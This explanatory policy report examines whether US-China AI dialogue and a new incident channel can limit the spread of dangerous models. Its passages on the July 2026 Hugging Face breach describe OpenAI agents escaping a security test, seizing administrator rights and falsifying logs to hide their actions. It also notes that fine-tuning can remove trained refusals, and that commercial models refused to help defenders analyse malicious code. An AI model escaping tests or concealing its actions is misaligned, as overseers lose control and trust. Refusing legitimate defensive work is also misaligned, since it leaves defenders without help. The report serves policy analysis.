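# Can US-China dialogue on AI address the spread of dangerous AI systems?

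## What AI proliferation is and how to judge a dialogue about it

AI proliferation is the spread of AI systems, or the means to build them, to more actors, including some who would use them to do harm. The word "proliferation" comes from arms control. The worry is mostly about non-state actors, meaning people or groups not acting for a government, such as criminal gangs and terrorist groups, but it extends to hostile governments. The subject entered high-level diplomacy in 2026, when the United States and China agreed to hold government talks on advanced AI and to open a line of communication for AI incidents.

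AI proliferation is the spread of three different things: finished models, tools built on them, and the means of making models. A finished model can be copied and shared like any other computer file. Tools, such as a program that directs a model to break into computer networks, can spread separately and are often free. The means of making a model are training data, large numbers of specialised chips, and engineering expertise, which all spread more slowly. A government that controls one of the three may be unable to control the others. For example, customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips but cannot stop someone from downloading a model.

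### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. They are stored in files that anyone with access can copy. Whoever has a copy and enough computing power can run and alter the model.

A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private. Customers can use it only through the developer's own service, so the developer can refuse a customer or change the model at any time. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, which means the developer can't control who uses those copies or how they alter them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe arrangements between these extremes, including services that let customers adjust a model without receiving it.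 They also warn against treating "open-weight" as a synonym for "open source", since most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data private. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. AI developers train models to refuse such tasks. They also filter requests and answers, and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. Someone who downloads the model's weights immediately escapes the developer's filters and monitoring, and can wear away the trained refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on new examples. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the cost and effort of this fine-tuning as minimal.

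Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. It can be done without knowing how the other model was built.

An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal by itself. For example, a chatbot asked about a trip to Rome lists some flights, while an agent compares the fares, fills in the form and pays. An agent framework, which engineers also call a "harness", is the software that connects a model to its tools and directs it. The framework may contain no model of its own and can work with models from different developers. Hall (2026) reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, thinks much of the danger lies in the harness and the surrounding infrastructure.

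### From a new capability to harm

Suppose a laboratory trains a model that can find unknown flaws in hospital software and write programs to exploit them. At first, only the laboratory's staff can use that ability. Patients are harmed only after three things happen: other people acquire the ability, someone builds it into a tool that works outside the laboratory, and someone uses the tool to attack a hospital.

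The example is plausible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with American and Chinese contributors, reports that new models raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000 percent. It also says scientists broadly expect attack abilities on the level of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, to spread, in some cases through open models.

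A government has the most power at the start of this path, provided the laboratory is in its territory. It can require tests before release and strong protection of the weights, or forbid the training altogether. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds other options, including protecting the algorithmic insights behind a model, providing "structured access" (a service open only to a limited set of users), limiting open release, and developing models that run only on particular hardware.

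The ability can then spread beyond the laboratory in several ways. The developer may publish the weights or sell access. A thief may steal the weights, a careless employee may leak them, a competitor may distil the model, or another laboratory may develop the same ability independently. A deal that blocks only one of these routes leaves the others open. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of release decisions, lists leakage, theft, independent development and foreign release as channels that later research could model separately, each with its own rate.

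Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but a determined group can find the file elsewhere. If only a few outsiders hold the weights privately, authorities might be able to stop further spread, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), but they would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

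*Who Does Withholding Delay?* separates the time a group needs to obtain a model from the time it needs to use the model effectively. Open release eliminates the first delay. The second depends on the group's skill and computing power, and on whether someone has already published a suitable tool. A free agent framework with built-in network scanning, for example, shortens the work for everyone. Police and prosecutors can pursue people who sell such tools to criminals, but a general ban would be awkward because security staff use similar software to test their own systems.

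The last place to intervene is the target. A hospital that has patched its software and keeps offline backups can withstand an attack far better, whichever model the attacker used. For biological weapons, companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Any government can promote such measures at home without a rival's agreement. But only the few governments with frontier laboratories can act at the early steps, so an understanding between two of them could matter most there.

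### The case for non-proliferation and the case against

Experts disagree about whether governments should try to stop the spread at all. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued in a 2025 strategy paper that they should. The policy researcher Helen Toner argues against their programme in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. By her summary, governments would track advanced chips to restrict where they go, secure the weights of models that terrorists could misuse, and rely on technical safeguards to keep models from helping with attacks.

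The three authors aim their non-proliferation measures only at malicious actors. They deal with the race between great powers separately, through deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. This separation is important for diplomacy because two states can go on competing and still share an interest in keeping a model that helps with bioweapons away from terrorists, who might strike either of them.

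Toner accepts most of the premises, agreeing that advanced AI could make mass-casualty attacks much easier, that enough people would try, and that defences are not ready. She objects that keeping a dangerous capability out of reach gets harder over time. The cost of building the very best model keeps rising, so a policy aimed at the frontier only has to cover a few large projects. But once somebody has reached a given level of capability, the cost of reaching it falls fast. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. The ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed level of this kind, so to keep it out of reach for good, authorities would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller machines, and would succeed less and less.

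Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and that adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months. A government that wanted to enforce limits would have to restrict not only chips but also open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones, through some system of licences. They also think this approach is brittle, because a single discovery that made training cheaper could undo it.

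Restriction can also hurt defenders. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hall writes that Hugging Face first tried to study the attack with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

These are strong arguments against trying to deny access permanently, but much weaker ones against delaying it. Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare for what attackers will soon have, and she supports limited measures to lengthen it. Kapoor and Narayanan also allow that restricting access might help in the short run. Defenders would also have more time to prepare if they learned earlier what is coming, which two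 governments could arrange by exchanging test results, without restricting any models.

The critics would instead strengthen society's defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued for this as a complement to controls on development and spread, which it expected to become less feasible as developers multiplied. The evidence for this alternative is thin too. In the international safety report, Bengio and colleagues find little concrete proof that most such measures work against AI-related harm, and Toner concedes that very fast progress could overwhelm them. A delay of some months is therefore worth having if someone uses it to strengthen the defences of hospitals, power grids and other systems. Whether US-China talks can help secure such a delay is a modest standard, and a fairer one than whether they can stop the spread altogether.

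### Why these two countries, and why they may not suffice

American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic lead in closed models, while Chinese developers lead in the use of open-weight ones. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight in August 2026. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper write in The Wire China that Chinese companies account for 41 percent of the models downloaded from Hugging Face, a site that China blocks. Both figures measure popularity and are weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. They do suggest that Washington has authority over the laboratories likely to develop a new capability first, and Beijing over many of those likely to release something similar to the public. The division is not clean, since OpenAI, Google and Meta have published weights too.

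A government that has the authority to act may still be unwilling to use it. Loke and Casper believe that both governments want open models to flourish and that both would suffer from the public backlash after a serious incident. They also describe obstacles to cooperation, since Chinese policymakers value open-weight AI for industrial upgrading and as a way to blunt American chip controls, while American officials fear losing their influence over the technology. Dylan Welch, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), advised low expectations just before the September summit, citing the two countries' different priorities, politics and business models. A bargain between the two also would not cover developers in third countries or model files already on thousands of disks. For this reason, Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, doubts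 that restrictions on American developers would keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere.

### What talks can produce, and four tests

Diplomats distinguish several kinds of outcome by how much they commit each side to do. A dialogue is an exchange of views, and neither party has to do anything afterwards. A confidence-building measure is a practical step that makes the other side's conduct easier to interpret, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, and it usually rests on a political promise. A binding agreement creates legal duties, so it needs verification, a way for each party to check that the other is complying. The talks agreed in 2026 are a dialogue, and the incident channel is a confidence-building measure.

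Modest talks can lead to further cooperation. Loke and Casper propose a technical working group that could later contribute to shared standards for high-risk open-weight models, and Welch sees early talks as groundwork for more serious coordination. But talks alone do not prevent anyone from obtaining a model. Whether the two governments could reduce a given risk depends on four tests.

1. Is the risk on the agenda? Before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, according to American press reports that Loke and Casper cite as unconfirmed, the list held three AI topics: unexpected behaviour of AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Officials are unlikely to settle a problem that neither side has raised.

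2. Can the two governments control its source? Either can order a company on its soil to hold back a model. Neither can recall one that strangers have already downloaded.

3. Can each check the other? Anyone can inspect published weights, which Loke and Casper count as a rare advantage between rivals who distrust each other. The inspection comes after publication, however, when the harm is past recall. For promises about closed models and chips, Toner sees potential in features built into chip firmware, though these need much more technical work.

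4. How much of the risk comes from elsewhere? If a developer in a third country offers the same capability a month later, perfect compliance in Washington and Beijing has bought a month.

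## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The two governments have agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a line for warning each other of incidents. They have not agreed on any step to keep dangerous models or tools from spreading. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described that as a goal in May 2026, but it is missing from the texts the two governments published after their September summit. After another meeting in November, President Donald Trump promised "joint guardrails" without explaining what they would restrict.

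### From Geneva to Beijing

Official talks on AI began under Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden. Washington and Beijing recognised a need for them in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, describes the outcomes as modest. The delegations issued no joint statement and planned no joint project. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Both sides showed interest in continuing.

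In November 2024, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with this result. The timing fits, though other diplomatic contacts might have led to the same understanding. The statement concerns how the two governments use their own arsenals, so it doesn't affect which AI systems a criminal gang can download. The two sides then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

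The subject returned when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Just before the visit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, pointed out that models such as Claude Mythos had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades. White House officials acknowledged that such systems made a communication channel with China essential, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. American newspapers expected the leaders to discuss three topics, including the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors.

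During the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would draw up a protocol on the safe handling of AI so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. This is the clearest statement of a non-proliferation aim in the record of these talks. A protocol would also go further than a dialogue, since it would normally set out what each side is to do.

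Beijing confirmed the talks on 19 May in more general language. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, announced that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue's purpose was to promote AI's development, improve its governance and serve the "common welfare of the international community". He mentioned neither a protocol nor non-state actors. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) describes both governments as worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. But only the American side had publicly tied the talks to keeping models away from such groups.

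### The September summit and its two texts

The first session took place in the United States during an eighth round of trade negotiations, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. That is why both governments later wrote of a "next" exchange.

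Bessent used these meetings mainly to work on the incident channel, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. He said the two sides had discussed risks including out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors, according to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). Misuse by non-state actors was therefore still under discussion days before the leaders met.

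Trump and Xi sounded far apart. On 24 September, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and rely on the Department of Justice instead of new guardrails, and claimed that China took the same view. Xi said the same day that the two countries had a responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control. The Business Times' *'Thucydides Trap', Taiwan warning and AI divide* reported both remarks.

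The White House published its account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's list of eight "deliverables and understandings" followed on 26 September. The table below compares the Chinese list, from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), with the American fact sheet, as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

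| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | No such clause |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Both countries agreed to establish one | The same |
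| Limits on the spread of AI models, tools or chips | None | None |
| Iran | Can never have a nuclear weapon | Should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons |
| Illegal drugs | China arrested 21 people, using American information | The two countries' agencies caught dozens of suspects |
| Military matters | Trump advocated arms control talks with Russia and China | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication |

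The clauses on the purpose of the talks and on the channel are almost identical, which suggests that officials settled the wording together. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American clause in the same words. Neither government promised to test models before release, hold back dangerous weights or act against people who sell attack tools. The texts do not name misuse as a subject, although the word "risks" is broad enough to include it.

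The disagreement over the name could matter if the two governments ever put obligations in writing. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because, he says, "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Researchers commonly use "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people, but a model well below that level could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Whichever name the negotiators chose, they would need a definition that covered such models.

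The drug clauses are a useful comparison because they also concern private groups that both governments want to stop. In August 2026, China arrested 21 of its citizens for making and distributing chemicals used to make illegal drugs, after American law enforcement shared information. The two countries could cooperate in a similar way against someone in China who sold an AI hacking service to criminals abroad, but the summit texts don't provide for this.

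### November: a speech, a summit and an unwritten promise

Specialists interviewed by VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, expected little from the next meeting. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected no breakthrough but thought a modest agreement could support later cooperation.

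On 10 November, Bessent described the American plans in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private organisation in New York. He said the dialogue should protect both countries against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In the most concrete promise so far, he said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also warned against illusions about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carried the speech, and *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the same passage on testing.

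Better testing could reduce AI proliferation indirectly. If a Chinese developer discovered before release that its model could help a novice build a biological weapon, it might decide to keep the weights private. But the developer could still release them, and Bessent did not say that a bad test result should prevent that. He also did not promise that the governments would exchange test results. Defenders would need to be warned if a Chinese laboratory's next model could attack a power grid, and American officials would not learn this just from knowing how the laboratory tests its models.

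Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Trump told reporters in Washington that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would therefore "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, called this a significant change for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win the race. Nobody announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. During the same trip, Trump had also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His remarks do not make clear whether a guardrail would be a shared rule on releasing models or merely a statement of principle.

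Bessent was more specific about another understanding, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he describes this in two ways that do not quite match. The first requires people to be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the second requires a human to be involved before a "major military operation" may begin. Under the second, a commander could approve an offensive and then leave an AI system to choose the targets, whereas the first would require a person to take part in each of those choices.

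VOA later reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told the broadcaster that the two countries needed to define which decisions must be left to humans. He warned that without such limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A human would then still be involved, but only to approve the machine's choice.

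The military understanding covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, and it suggests that human control is what the two governments agree on most easily. Xi had called for human control in September, and Bessent promised in his New York speech to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". But the understanding addresses how armies use AI, so even if both armies kept to it perfectly, it would not affect a terrorist group looking for an open-weight model.

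It is unclear whether the AI exchange due in November took place as a separate meeting. Reports on the Shenzhen trip by NPR, Reuters and VOA describe what the leaders or their officials said about AI but mention no such meeting. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and The Korea Times had written that the "next exchange" promised in September was probably that meeting. The governments may therefore count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. If so, there was probably little time for the technical detail needed to compare test methods.

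The next opportunity comes in December, when Trump hosts the G20, a group of large economies, at his Doral resort in Miami. He and Xi confirmed in September that they would meet there, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. It would be their fourth meeting of the year. Neither government has published an AI agenda for the meeting or a date for the guardrails.

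### Why the Treasury leads the talks

The same senior officials deal with tariffs, soybeans and the risks of advanced AI. In May, China proposed a formal mechanism on AI under Bessent and China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, according to a source cited by Republic World. The September session then took place within the trade negotiations. The AI talks now run alongside two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, which Bessent praised in a New York speech described in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

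A practical reason for this is that the trade teams meet often and have a comparatively stable relationship, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The analysis contrasts them with the Geneva talks, which belonged to diplomacy and scientific exchange. If an AI problem comes up in one round of trade talks, the same people can return to it a few weeks later, whereas the Geneva meeting had no successor for two years.

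The Treasury also has its own interest in AI misuse. Bessent has warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale, and has urged the financial sector to prepare. Because he is responsible for the banking system, he has good reason to raise cyberattacks by non-state actors with Beijing, but less obvious reason to raise biological weapons, which fall outside his department's usual work.

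This arrangement is weak on technical expertise. Republic World reported that expectations were low in May partly because neither finance ministry specialises in AI. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, which Brookings published in July 2026, that the Geneva meeting stalled, and they want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts. The Treasury could borrow such experts from elsewhere in the government. An exchange on testing would hardly be possible without them, because somebody has to judge whether the other side's tests would detect a dangerous ability.

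The trade channel also exposes AI safety to bargaining over other matters. Fudan's analysts expected the dialogue to lean towards trade questions, including export controls. Beijing could, for example, ask for easier access to American chips in return for restricting Chinese open-weight developers. Bessent could not grant that alone, since the Commerce Department administers the chip rules. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, after a two-month extension. If the truce collapsed, the officials who handle AI might stop meeting.

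The channel has survived some friction so far. The Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, and the leaders still met three days later. But one summit is a small sample, and a tariff dispute could do more damage than a chip rule because the trade teams meet mainly to discuss tariffs.

### Whether the talks are worth holding

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, used to work for the National Security Council, which advises the president. He told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. The United States is ahead in AI, he argued, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China therefore has little reason to accept limits that could preserve the American lead, while the United States fears giving its advantage away.

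McGuire is sceptical about further agreements but still sees a use for dialogue. He said it could help each government understand the risks of advanced AI and serve as a confidence-building measure. The Carnegie Endowment took a similar position in May. It called scepticism about official talks appropriate and noted that former American officials shared it, but supported putting AI on the summit agenda. It argued that Chinese models would probably soon match the best American ones at finding software flaws, and that people could misuse either country's models anywhere.

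Much therefore depends on what officials say in the talks. If Chinese officials explained how their laboratories assess an open-weight model before release, Washington could better judge how much to rely on those checks. If both sides only repeated their public positions on "risks and benefits", neither would learn much. The 2024 talks are weak evidence either way, because they led, at most, to one sentence about nuclear weapons and did not create a working group.

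MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that the two governments exchange technical practices without negotiating, and focus on cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures. They would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models, since these subjects could easily wreck a first meeting. The governments could then compare tests for a model that helps with weapons, but could not discuss whether its developer should publish the weights. These limits may be sensible at first, but they would be a poor permanent arrangement for anyone who hopes that the two governments will slow the spread of such models.

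Older arms control is an imperfect guide to how such talks might develop. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* observes that arms negotiators dealt mostly with threats from one state to another, whereas AI also brings threats from non-state actors and from systems that do not behave as intended. In addition, American AI is developed by several competing companies. To carry out an agreement, a president could order the army to destroy missiles, but would have to persuade or compel a private developer to hold back a model, and might have to do so again when a competitor finished a similar one.

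Unofficial talks have covered misuse in more detail. In these "Track II" dialogues, scholars, scientists and former officials can explore ideas without committing their governments. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that Chinese and American experts have kept meeting quietly despite the tensions. They have discussed cyberattacks that use AI, risks from combining AI with biology, confidence-building measures and the meaning of basic terms. Discussing definitions is useful groundwork because officials cannot report an "incident" to each other until they agree on what the word covers.

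The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) published the conclusions of another such meeting, held in October 2025 on the digital economy. The participants agreed that AI poses systemic risks that no country can address alone. They also supported high-level negotiations, with experts taking part, on trade disputes such as tariffs and rare earths. The conclusions are more an agreement that cooperation is needed than a plan to prevent misuse.

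Sun Chenghao, a Chinese scholar of US-China relations, sees these meetings as a supplement to official diplomacy. Sun argues in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that think tanks, scholars and retired officers can keep communication going and build a consensus that official talks can later use. For a problem such as the release of dangerous model weights, they could work out which abilities should cause concern and how to test for them. The two governments would still have to adopt the results, and neither has published anything since September that commits it to do so.

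## The incident channel and how it would work

Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described the incident channel as a way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own AI models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government had yet said who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what the recipient should do about one. The two leaders were due to settle such details in Shenzhen. China's account of their meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. But press reports from the summit mention no operating rules, so the two governments still have to work out most of the procedure.

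### From a company's logs to a foreign government

Someone has to notice an incident before anyone can report it. The developer of a closed model is well placed to do this because every request passes through its servers. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a suspected Chinese state-linked group had used its Claude model to automate spying on roughly 30 organisations. Imran Khalid points out in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) that the company itself caught the operation. An open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer sends its developer no record of how it is used, so the victim has to discover the attack and may never learn which model the attacker used.

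The company then has to tell its government. Paul Triolo, who specialises in China and technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. Each country already has some rules of this kind, but neither wrote them for sharing reports with a foreign government.

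In the United States, the duty to report incidents comes from state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. California may, but need not, forward reports to the federal government, which would run the channel.

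California's definition of a critical safety incident also has a gap that matters for proliferation. It covers the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a criminal gang stole a frontier model, the law would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt, and by then the gang could have sold copies.

Chinese rules set much shorter deadlines but cover a different kind of event. Since November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, within one hour for operators of critical infrastructure and four hours for most other companies. The rules mainly cover damage to a company's own networks and data. A Chinese company would have to report that an AI agent had broken into its servers, but a Chinese laboratory has no equally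 clear duty to report that its own agent had broken into someone else's servers abroad.

Companies may also prefer to keep quiet. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). In October 2026, outside investigators reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese technology company Tencent had been seeking information from a map app. Tencent then acknowledged that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways while it was evaluating other companies' models, but said it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting.

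Next, the government has to judge whether the event is serious enough to report abroad. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American negotiators had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash.

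Triolo suggests sending a notice when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would give earlier warning but might fill the channel with minor cases, such as an agent opening a page it should not have. Limiting notices to serious harm would mean fewer messages, but most would arrive after the damage had occurred.

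Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government reporting an accident mainly wants to convince the other government that nobody ordered it. A government reporting an attack by a criminal gang wants help catching the culprits, but asking for help doesn't work if the other government may be employing them. In the Claude case, Washington would have been asking the government it suspected for help.

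Each side then needs people who can write incident notices and understand the ones they receive. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. These staff would handle ordinary incidents, but Sisson says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

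Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* offers the most detailed design, a coordinating group with subgroups that include technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The group would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set the notification procedure and review incidents afterwards. Existing military channels would handle military AI in the physical world. MacCarthy and Schonander also want technical experts in the two governments to meet often. An engineer who has already discussed test methods with a foreign counterpart is less likely to misread a hurried message in an emergency.

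Finally, the recipient has to act. It might block an internet address, cancel stolen passwords, warn other likely victims or hold back from retaliating. Neither government has promised to do any of this. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack. Khalid wants them to agree in advance on what each should do when an autonomous system does something that neither government ordered.

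Such an agreement could meet resistance in Washington. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supports the dialogue but has warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". That objection probably wouldn't apply to a list of emergency contacts, but it might apply to a rule requiring American companies to report their accidents so that officials can tell Beijing.

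### The Hugging Face breach with a Chinese victim

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how quickly a notice might need to arrive. Nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part after escaping from a security test, and they falsified logs to try to hide their actions. According to the timeline relayed in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, they gained administrator rights over several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours. Both companies could handle the breach under American law. The table shows what the channel could have carried if the victim had been a similar platform in China.

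| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the channel could have carried |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | A question from Beijing about the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents of unknown origin | A second, more urgent question |
| 19 July | OpenAI starts investigating related break-ins on its own systems | An early warning, if OpenAI had reported its suspicions |
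| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents attacked Hugging Face | The first confirmed notice from Washington |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly | Further technical details |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish long reports | Evidence to support the notice |

Washington could not have sent a confirmed notice before 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and by then it would have protected very little. That day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help cancel some of the platform's credentials, which OpenAI had found during its investigation, but Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

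No American law guaranteed disclosure even by that date. California's 15-day limit, counted from OpenAI's discovery, would have expired on 4 August, and the attack may not have met the state's definition of a critical safety incident because it injured nobody. OpenAI chose to go public sooner, but a company with more to hide might have waited.

A notice on 20 July could still have changed how Beijing interpreted the attack. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had called in outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. SecurityBrief UK reported that the company did not yet know whether the attacker had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an unrestricted open-weight model. Investigators in China would have faced the same question in a worse political climate. Chinese agencies have publicly accused American intelligence of hacking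 Chinese institutions, and a fast, skilled intrusion that falsified logs would have looked like another such attack. LaRoche finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

Beijing might have gained more by asking Washington about the attack early than by waiting for an explanation. If the breach was serious enough to fall under the Chinese reporting rules, the platform would have had to tell its regulator within hours, and Chinese officials could have asked Washington by 13 July. If Washington had immediately passed the question to every American frontier laboratory, OpenAI might have searched its logs several days sooner. That could also have helped other potential victims, since the agents seem to have spent several days online before anyone stopped them, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI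 took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

For this to work, Beijing would have to admit to a rival that somebody had broken into an important Chinese company, and trust Washington to look for the answer. Even so, the channel should carry questions from the victim's government as well as notices from the government of the company at fault, though Bessent's description mentions only the notices.

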